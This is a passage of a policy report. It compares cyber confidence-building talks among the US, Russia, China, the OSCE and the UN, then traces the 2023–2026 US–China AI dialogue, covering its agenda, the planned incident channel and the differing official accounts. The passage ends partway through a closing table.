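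In September 2026 the United States and China said only that their next round of AI talks would be in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped that round would produce a "structured ongoing dialogue". The two governments could exchange written answers about their testing methods on a fixed date each year, which would need no visit, and schedule meetings separately. They could also meet at conferences both already attend, so neither would have to invite the other. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams planned to hold their February 2025 round alongside the Munich Security Conference.

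## What cyber talks put on their agendas, and what came of it

Governments had been trying for about ten years to agree on confidence-building measures for computer networks when the United States and China held their first official talks on AI. Some of these cyber talks stopped within a year, while others have continued through a war between members. In most of them, governments argued early on about what the subject was.

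### Cybersecurity or information security

Western governments usually speak of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computers, networks and the data on them. Russia and China have preferred "information security", which also covers the content of information and its effect on people. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a UN code of conduct under which states would cooperate to curb information that encouraged separatism or undermined another country's political stability.

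The choice of term can change what a measure covers. Suppose a news site in country A accuses the president of country B of corruption. If the two countries have a hotline for cybersecurity incidents, B has no reason to call, because nobody has broken into anything. If the hotline is for information security incidents, B could report the article and ask A to take it down. Officials in A would then have to discuss censorship or appear to ignore the agreement. Russian and Chinese officials object to the narrower term, cybersecurity, because it covers the hacking that Washington complains about but leaves out foreign political influence, which they consider at least as dangerous.

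Diplomats avoided the problem by using a third term, "information and communications technologies" (ICTs), and phrases such as "security of and in the use of ICTs". An American can take "in the use of" to mean attacks launched from a computer, while a Russian can take it to include propaganda. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the 57-member body that grew out of the Helsinki conference, uses "cyber/ICT security", which Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, calls a pragmatic compromise.

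Attempts to agree on common definitions have failed. In 2013 the OSCE's members agreed to share their national terms and eventually try to write a common glossary. Serbia took on the first task. University students found more than 1,800 terms in 225 documents that members had shared, and the list has since grown to over 2,000. The organisers no longer aim to write the common glossary. At the UN, Iran, Argentina and Kazakhstan were among the states that suggested a shared terminology, but Dominioni reports that other delegations expected the work to take too long and fail. States settled for sharing their own views on technical terms if they wished.

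The argument over what belongs on the agenda continues. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account of UN talks held in July, calls the subject "international information security", a phrase that does not appear in the forum's official name. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the same session, lists the use of digital technologies to interfere in countries' internal affairs among the threats discussed.

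Russia is also pressing for a wider agenda under the UN convention against cybercrime. A Russian foreign ministry official wants to extend the convention and says negotiations on an additional protocol will begin in January 2027, according to ComNews' *МИД РФ призвал расширить конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026). But Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, says the January meeting is to consider whether to negotiate, and sees it as another opening for Russia to promote control of information.

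The division is less clear than it was in 2011. Since Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election, Western governments have also treated some foreign content as a security threat. Both sides might now accept foreign influence as a subject for talks, but each would probably want to discuss only the other's activities.

### Washington and Moscow try a broad agenda, then a narrow one

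In June 2013 the American and Russian presidents announced their governments' first cyber confidence-building measures. Obama and Putin (2013), in *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia*, described threats "to or in the use of" ICTs as political-military, criminal and terrorist. This was broad enough for almost anything either side wanted to raise. The measures themselves were much narrower. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013), they consisted mainly of three ways to send a message:

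- The two countries' computer emergency response teams, the technical staff who deal with attacks on networks, would regularly exchange data on malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- Either government could make a formal inquiry about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had linked in 1987 and staffed around the clock.
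- In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak directly to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure telephone line.

The channels suited incidents of different seriousness. If malicious software from Russian addresses had appeared in an American bank, technicians could have compared samples. If the software had started to shut down payments across the country, the State Department could have asked Russia's defence ministry for an explanation, and the two senior officials could have talked if the answer was unsatisfactory. The governments could use these channels without agreeing on what information security meant. The two militaries also exchanged unclassified strategy papers.

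A new working group was to assess threats and propose further measures. It first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. Russia seized Crimea a few months later, and the United States suspended the group's parent commission. Pleil dates the end of the bilateral measures to 2014.

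At least one of the channels still worked after that. On 31 October 2016, American officials used the link between the nuclear risk centres to warn Moscow about hacking connected with the presidential election. The link probably outlasted the working group because nobody had to arrange a meeting to use it and both governments needed it for nuclear messages anyway. The warning's effect is hard to judge. American officials saw no attack on the vote count the following week, but outsiders do not know whether Moscow had planned one.

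In 2021 the two governments tried a much narrower subject: ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That May, criminals used it against the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days. In June, President Biden met President Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to cyberattacks. The two agreed that experts would hold talks.

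Ransomware was a promising subject by the tests analysts apply to AI. The Russian government could act against criminals without admitting anything about its own hackers, and arrests would be visible. In January 2022 Russia's security service said it had detained members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at the request of the United States. Some American observers suspected that Moscow was offering the arrests as a favour while its troops gathered on Ukraine's border. Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks later, and the talks ended, having lasted roughly eight months. The narrow agenda had produced a result that the broad one had not, but the talks still did not survive a crisis over another issue.

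### Washington and Beijing: a working group and a promise

The United States and China also set up a cyber working group in 2013. The Americans mainly wanted to discuss the theft of trade secrets. That February, the security company Mandiant had published a report tracing years of such theft to a unit of the Chinese military. Then Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much the United States spied through the internet, which gave Chinese officials a grievance of their own to raise.

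The US-China cyber working group first met in July 2013. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had brought such charges against employees of a foreign government. China suspended the working group in response, which left the two governments without a regular forum on cyber issues. The agenda had no rule to keep outside legal action from disrupting the meetings, and American prosecutors could hardly have promised to delay charges.

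The United States and China returned to the issue in September 2015, when the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking and Xi was about to visit Washington. Each president promised that his government would not conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage. Pleil notes that they also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for information about malicious activity. Ministers from the two countries then met regularly to discuss cybercrime until October 2017, by which time the meetings had a new format.

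The promise covered only theft meant to help companies. Earlier in 2015 the US government had disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 22 million people from its personnel office. The promise would not have forbidden that theft, because personnel files are useful to an intelligence service, not a company. This limit made agreement possible, since neither government was willing to give up spying. But it also meant that an outsider who found a stolen file would have to know why it was taken to tell whether the promise had been broken.

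### Did the promise reduce hacking?

The best-known evidence is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the American security company that then owned Mandiant. The study tracked 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 into American networks and 80 into networks in 25 other countries and territories. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients, the networks it monitored for customers and its security products.

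FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) cites FireEye figures showing that intrusions fell by over 90%, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly figures cover intrusions active at the time, so a group that stayed in one network for six months would presumably be counted six times. After the promise, FireEye saw 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, while one of its analysts told FCW that the company had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013.

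Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise. The decline in intrusions is hard to credit to that promise, because it began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye offers several other explanations. American pressure fits the dates well, since the United States charged the five officers in May 2014 and Obama authorised sanctions for hacking in April 2015. Xi was also reorganising the military and bringing its hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state resources for private work. Public exposure may have made the old methods harder to use, though FireEye had some interest in that explanation because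 Mandiant's report was the best-known exposure.

The hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would mean that attacks fell by less than FireEye recorded. FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods, although it described the remaining activity as more focused and calculated. Some of the hacking may have moved to other countries. One group appeared to stop attacking American organisations but broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, sometimes using servers in the United States.

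A larger weakness is that FireEye counted intrusions, while the promise was about theft for commercial gain. It describes ten cases of hacking against companies in late 2015 and the first half of 2016. The hackers stole passwords, installed hidden ways back in and, in two cases, gathered files, apparently to take them. FireEye did not report seeing them remove trade secrets in any of the ten cases during that period. Some of the files concerned navigation technology, which could help an air force or a company that sells aircraft. FireEye acknowledges that classifying such a case with confidence requires knowing how the data were eventually used.

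Later evidence suggests that the theft resumed or had never fully stopped. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men from a Chinese security firm with hacking companies including Siemens to steal business secrets, and said the hacking had continued into 2017. In December 2018 they charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security in a hacking campaign against technology companies and firms that managed other companies' networks. American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise, and China denied it. No court has tested the charges in either case at trial. Washington had also begun a trade war with China by the time of the second case, so it had more reason to publicise the allegations.

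The involvement of a civilian ministry also fits the view that Chinese hacking was shifting from easily detected military units to more careful operators. The promise may have helped for a year or two, but Beijing also feared sanctions then and was reorganising its hackers anyway, so FireEye's figures cannot show how much difference the promise made.

### The OSCE's sixteen measures

The OSCE set up a working group on cyber measures in 2012. Its members adopted 11 measures in 2013 and five more in 2016, all voluntary. Decisions need consensus, so the United States and Russia accepted both sets, including the 2016 set, which followed the seizure of Crimea. In 2017 the members decided to stop adding measures for the time being and put the existing ones into practice. From 2018 individual states could "adopt" a measure and work out how it should operate.

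Under this broad agenda, states may share their views of threats, their laws and strategies, and their plans for protecting essential services such as power grids. The measures closest to Cold War practice deal with communication, and Pleil's figures for these are encouraging. About 60% of members had named a point of contact in 2015, and all but one have now done so. The OSCE's staff test the contacts twice a year. Contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details in a simple test, and 48 hours to respond to an imaginary cross-border incident in harder ones.

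States have also used the network for real incidents. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an attack, the Czech Republic warned others about hackers targeting hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Germany shared information about a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for local governments. The OSCE does not track how often members use the network, so these are cases that the states chose to publicise.

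The third measure, which lets a state that suspects another of an attack ask for consultations, is the most relevant to preventing a war. Germany and Switzerland developed a procedure for it, and members held exercises on it in 2024 and 2025. Pleil rates the measure as "widely implemented" but reports that no state has used it in a real case. During those years Russia was at war with Ukraine, another OSCE member, and cyberattacks were part of the war. A consultation procedure may be of little use once a government no longer cares whether its actions look hostile. It could still help two members that both want to avoid a fight, though an exercise cannot show how they would behave under pressure.

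The working group has at least kept meeting, usually four times a year. According to the research organisation Virtual Routes (2026), one of its directors briefed the group on AI and cybersecurity in Vienna on 23 November 2026.

### The UN: from expert reports to a directory

Six groups of government experts, each with 15 to 25 members, discussed cyber issues at the UN from 2004 to 2021. A group needed consensus to issue a report, and four of the six reached it. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, lists their reports as those of 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2013 and 2015 reports recommended that states name points of contact and share information about incidents.

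The group that finished in 2017 produced no report because its members could not agree on how international law applies to cyber operations, especially the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Cuba argued that the proposed wording would help to turn cyberspace into a battlefield. The experts were also discussing less controversial confidence-building measures, but they had to adopt a single report or none, so the legal dispute blocked these measures too. This was a small example of what critics of linked agendas warn about. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival forums, an expert group that the United States supported and a working group, open to every UN member, that Russia supported.

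A second working group, which met from 2021 to 2025, agreed on eight voluntary measures. One creates a global directory of points of contact. The others encourage steps that many states already take, such as holding consultations, publishing their strategies, running training courses and cooperating with companies. Pleil found it hard to tell whether states were carrying out several of these measures, because almost any workshop would count.

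States also kept some subjects off the list. Few supported a proposal to be more open about their own cyber capabilities. China, the Netherlands and Singapore favoured a measure on reporting weaknesses in software, but states did not adopt a separate measure and instead put guidance on the subject into another part of their work. Delegations including the United States and Britain asked to delete proposals that tied confidence-building to market access. Late in the talks, several states argued against adding any measures until governments had carried out the existing eight.

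The directory launched on 9 May 2024, 11 years after the 2013 expert report mentioned it. Some governments had worried about their sovereignty, the UN's budget and duplication of regional networks, so negotiators kept the directory's functions modest. It stores no sensitive messages. A state with a question calls or emails another state's contact, describes the incident and says how urgent it is. The contact can answer immediately or promise to look into it, and the two agree on a channel for the rest of the conversation.

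Of the 193 UN members, 92 had named contacts by the day of the launch, and about 120 had by mid-2025. The UN sent test messages in June and December 2024, and 60–70% of those contacted replied. Pleil says contacts have 48 hours to answer, while Dominioni says 24. If 92 states were registered and 65% of them replied, a message to a random UN member would have had about a 31% chance of getting an answer (0.48 × 0.65). The odds have probably improved as more states have joined. But the tests took place in calm conditions, and a contact who can confirm receiving an email may not have the authority to say anything useful about an attack.

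### The permanent mechanism in 2026

The working group's final report, which states adopted by consensus in July 2025, replaced temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. States first argued there over the agenda: at the organisational session in March 2026, Russia and Iran asked for changes to the draft agenda, saying it should match the agreed mandate exactly, and the meeting ended without a decision, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted governments informally. States then adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection when the first full session opened on 20 July, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

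The agenda keeps the broad structure of the earlier talks, with items on threats, voluntary rules, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with fewer resources. Russia wants the mechanism to work towards legally binding agreements and, according to NAIIS, also proposed UN-run cyber exercises. Cuba told the July session that confidence-building measures were useful in the absence of a binding treaty but could not guarantee peace on their own. Many other delegations wanted to focus on making the existing measures work.

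Small states made the most practical complaints. In a transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Vanuatu's delegate explains that the directory, a separate network for cybercrime, the regional arrangements and the technical response teams all rely on "the same handful of officials". The delegate asked for clear guidance on which channel to use for what. Australia's Permanent Mission warned against using the directory to overwhelm other countries' contacts with requests. A rival could send dozens of inquiries and then complain that nobody had answered.

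Tonga said that when hackers attacked its health system in 2025, it quickly got help from partners it already knew. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those it held responsible. But these were friendly governments, and the directory is most needed between states without such relationships. Argentina's delegate said that test messages matter less than whether states trust the directory enough to use it in earnest.

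The mechanism has had little time to do more than organise itself. Its thematic groups, which are meant to discuss practical details, meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. Global Partners Digital (2026), an internet policy group, warns that progress could stall if members take consensus to mean unanimity.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Breadth | Precision | Outcome |
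|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian measures, 2013 | Broad working group, three message channels | High for the channels | Group stopped in 2014; one channel in use in 2016 |
| US–China working group, 2013 | Broad | Low | Suspended after ten months |
| US–China promise, 2015 | One act | Medium, since it depends on purpose | Intrusions fell; the US alleged new theft by 2017; ministers met until 2017 |
| US–Russian ransomware talks, 2021 | One type of crime | High | Some arrests; ended after eight months |
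| OSCE measures, 2013 and 2016 | Broad | High for contacts, low for most others | Still active in November 2026 |
| UN expert group, 2016–17 | Broad | Low on the disputed law | No report |
| UN measures and directory, 2023–24 | Broad | High for the directory | Still active, with growing membership |

A narrow agenda did not make talks last. The ransomware talks had the narrowest agenda and ended within months, while the OSCE has kept its broad list for 13 years. Precision seems instead to have helped officials track compliance. When a measure required a named contact or a reply within a set time, they could count which states had complied and follow up with the rest. They could do little of this when a measure asked states to exchange views.

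The clearest difference is between bilateral and multilateral talks. Three of the four bilateral forums stopped within a year, and the fourth, the ministers' meetings on cybercrime, stopped after about two years. Two of the three multilateral forums are still running. This could easily be a coincidence. If the number of members made no difference and two of the seven forums survived, both survivors would be multilateral one time in seven. The cases are also not independent, since both sets of talks between Washington and Moscow ended after Russia attacked Ukraine.

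The United States and Russia are a better comparison because they took part in bilateral and multilateral talks at the same time. Their bilateral working group stopped in 2014, but two years later they accepted five new measures in the OSCE. A government can stay in a forum of 57 states without appearing to do its rival a favour, and the staff in Vienna can send out test messages even when the two governments aren't talking to each other. But the OSCE's voluntary measures were also less demanding than regular bilateral exchanges of technical data, so the larger forum may have lasted mainly because taking part was easier.

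## The agenda of the United States–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

When the United States and China agreed to talk about AI in 2023, their ministers had not held regular meetings on cybercrime for about six years. The two governments began with the risks of advanced AI, a subject so broad that neither had to give anything up by accepting it. They have since agreed on a few narrower items, although they have often described the same meeting differently.

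### From Woodside to Geneva

President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. They made no pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, though newspapers had reported that they might. The White House said they affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. China's account listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas for cooperation. The dispute over chips was already present at the summit, where Xi complained about American export controls and Biden defended them, but neither government made the AI talks depend on settling it.

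Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip export controls. Yang Tao, who heads the North American department of China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese side. His delegation came from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

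*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, infers each side's aims from the people it chose. China put its specialists on America in charge instead of the officials who usually negotiate on technical AI governance, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. Washington sent people who worked on technology and national security, and seems to have wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

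Both governments reported a constructive exchange about AI risks and how each country manages them, but their accounts differ over the complaints. The White House wrote that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). A spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). It probably included surveillance and disinformation. China's account, translated by Geopolitechs, omits the American complaint and records China's own "stern stance" on American restrictions in AI. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, takes these restrictions to mean export controls.

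Webster and Hass had advised the governments to set both grievances aside, but each side raised its own in Geneva, and the meeting still went ahead. A rival can tolerate a grievance stated for the record much more easily than a demand to negotiate over it. Neither account describes any bargaining over chips or surveillance.

The two governments also disagreed about where countries should make rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role. The American account mentioned only "global consensus", without saying who should build it. The two governments still met, but their difference left open whether the meeting was supposed to produce its own rules or contribute to work in a larger forum.

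The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. RSIS's assessment was more positive, because both governments had set low expectations and the meeting established a precedent while relations were tense. It also warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

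### One sentence about nuclear weapons

A second round seemed likely that summer. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat. China's account of their talks indicated that another AI meeting would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The two governments never held that meeting. At the UN, meanwhile, they co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions, which committed them to very little.

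At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account of the meeting contained the same commitment in nearly the same words, and both governments added that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. In May 2024, a State Department official had publicly urged China to match the commitment that the United States had made in 2022, and RSIS had recommended the subject the same month.

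Matching accounts were an improvement on Geneva, because an official in either country could later quote the sentence without an argument over whether the other side had accepted it. But the sentence is very narrow and does not cover early warning or advice to commanders, where an AI error might do most to start a war. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, and a president approved it two minutes later with no time to check the report, the government would still have kept its word because a human made the decision.

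Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, calls the nuclear understanding the only concrete one the two governments had reached on AI.

### The pause, and why it ended

The Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department both lapsed after President Trump took office in January 2025. A person who had advised the incoming administration to continue the dialogue recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the new team had a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and showed little interest. The two governments still argued about AI, but mostly about chips and access to computing power. By September 2026, as Xiao observed, they had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI's risks.

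The same newspaper report attributes the change of mind to Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic introduced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The model alarmed officials in both capitals, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May they quietly explored reviving talks about an emergency channel. A senior American official compared it to the channels the two countries already had on other subjects.

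Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May and said the two countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, so observers had to infer the American agenda from television interviews, which were not entirely consistent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that rivals would find them hard to adopt: "It does not really work that way too much."

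American officials also played down chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 14 May that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to Fudan University. A day later Trump said they "didn't come up". He added that China had not approved purchases of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that the United States was willing to license, because it wanted to develop its own chips. Unlike Trump's remark, Greer's allows for a brief discussion of the controls, but both suggest that the leaders could agree to talk about AI without resolving the dispute over export controls.

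### New York, September 2026

China said little in advance about the first round. On 7 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the talks would take place mid-month and what Beijing hoped for. The spokesperson said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

The expected American agenda was more public. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that Washington would raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worried that the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough. Each government thus had questions about the other's companies, whereas in 2024 the main complaints were about the governments' own actions.

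The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. The bank took no part but lent the rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, and their staffs continued the talks on Monday. Tariffs took up much of the agenda, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes the participants as economic officials preparing for that week's summit.

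Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a channel of communication rather than anything like a treaty, and said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanciuc, Beijing had wanted to reopen the subject of these controls more consistently than any other.

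China did not respond publicly to the proposal that day. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard wording for such talks.

The commerce ministry gave more detail on 24 September. According to China's National Business Daily, it said that He and Bessent, as the two countries' lead officials, had held the first dialogue on AI within the economic and trade consultations. China had also called the Geneva meeting a "first" dialogue, so the ministry's wording suggests that Beijing regarded the New York talks as a new forum rather than a second round of the Geneva talks.

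### Two texts from one summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording on AI in the table below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

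| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and mentions no agreement on a term |

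Apart from the name, the two accounts match closely. Both governments accepted a dialogue, a rough date and an incident channel.

The published wording is weaker than Bessent's original proposal that the two countries notify each other of serious incidents. They agreed to set up a channel for this, but neither text obliges them to use it. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

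China put the AI dialogue seventh on its list of eight results, between cooperation against illegal drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. The list does not mention export controls, and it contains no protest about American restrictions like the one after Geneva. Beijing may have decided to pursue its complaint elsewhere, or it may have left the complaint out because the text lists points of agreement, where a government would not normally put a grievance.

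Below the eight results, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The AI channel and the military channel are therefore separate projects. An accident involving military AI could fall under either, and neither text specifies which office would call which.

### Whether "super intelligence" changes the subject

Trump preferred the term "super intelligence." Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds human abilities at almost everything. Under that definition, a "super intelligence" dialogue would cover only the most advanced models, or perhaps none that exist yet. It would exclude a simple program that shut down a power grid, which an "AI" dialogue would clearly cover.

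In government documents, American officials seem to use "SI" more broadly, mostly as a replacement for "AI". On 2 November the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a report on managing "SI incidents" (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). These included attacks on SI systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. More than 400 people had discussed the same problems at a workshop in May. The institute's description does not limit the term to systems that exceed human ability.

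CBS News also reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not adopt it in its own text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" throughout. The difference does little harm as long as each government reads its own term as covering ordinary AI, rather like the use of "ICTs" in cyber talks. But an official who did not want to discuss an accident could argue that the software responsible was not "super intelligence". Stating that both terms cover the same systems would remove that excuse.

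### China's expectations for November

On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship based on fairness and reciprocity. China took the same approach on both points in Geneva, though the American president and the lead ministry in Beijing have since changed.

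The change of ministry became visible on 8 October, when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for the date of the new dialogue's first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry, which had handled the talks in 2024, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service.

That month, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in the November AI dialogue"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described Chinese thinking more fully. A person connected with China's negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November. The account expected officials to try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report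 and how. It also expected them to place AI in a wider framework that gave China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard.

This commentary was unofficial, but it is useful because Beijing had published no agenda of its own by September. The first two items fit the incident channel that Washington had proposed. The third reflects China's long-standing preference for a broader forum. Export controls were not among the three, which is some evidence that China did not intend to make them a condition for this round.

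### New chip rules in the week of a summit

Bessent gave the most detailed American description of the agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. He added that his audience should have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

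Testing before release was a more specific subject than anything in the September texts. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so the subject could be awkward at home. American officials can describe how companies and government experts test models without promising to require such tests. If Chinese officials ask what the United States does when a model fails, the answer may depend on rules the administration has not decided to adopt.

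A week after the speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Until then, Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could use them remotely. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access had been "curtailed", and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

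The timing went against Xiao's suggestion to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. The summit took place as planned.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi spoke in his opening remarks about managing differences, while Trump spoke about Iran, energy and farm exports. An adviser at a Washington consultancy told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two governments might start with farm trade to build trust.

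Bessent made the claim about military AI the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "super intelligence" should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition", because neither country wanted a major operation to begin without human involvement.

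China's account mentions human control of AI only in general terms. This is compatible with the US account, since a general principle could cover armed forces, but the two accounts do not establish a joint military commitment. In Shenzhen, only the United States described an agreement on military operations, whereas in Lima both governments had published the same sentence about nuclear weapons.

Bessent's version would go much further than the nuclear understanding, since it could cover a naval attack, a large cyber operation or the release of a drone swarm. American and Chinese officers would need to know whether a human had to approve each target or only the start of the operation. Bessent may have accurately reported a conversation in which Xi agreed in general terms. But until China publishes something similar, the military understanding is best treated as an American account of the meeting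 and a possible subject for the next meeting.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of talks they had promised for November. On 23 November Brookings planned an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), and its notice described the countries as still moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. A day later Gilad Abiri published a column in the Chinese business outlet Caixin arguing that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside the column still listed the next exchange for November.

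Officials had six days left at that point, so they may have held the round quietly at the end of the month. They may also have postponed it, or counted the discussions around the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange. The last explanation is plausible because Bessent had said in his speech that the summit would advance the dialogue. A meeting between presidents would not have given experts much time to compare definitions or tests, the work that Chinese commentators had expected.

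Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the governments publish a joint account of the AI dialogue there, it should help show whether the November round produced anything.

### What the agenda includes and leaves out

The table combines the published texts with what officials have told reporters.

| Subject | Position by late 2026 | Who wanted what |
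|---|---|---|
| General risks and benefits of AI | Included | Both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | Included, with no published threshold or duty to report | The US proposed it and China accepted |
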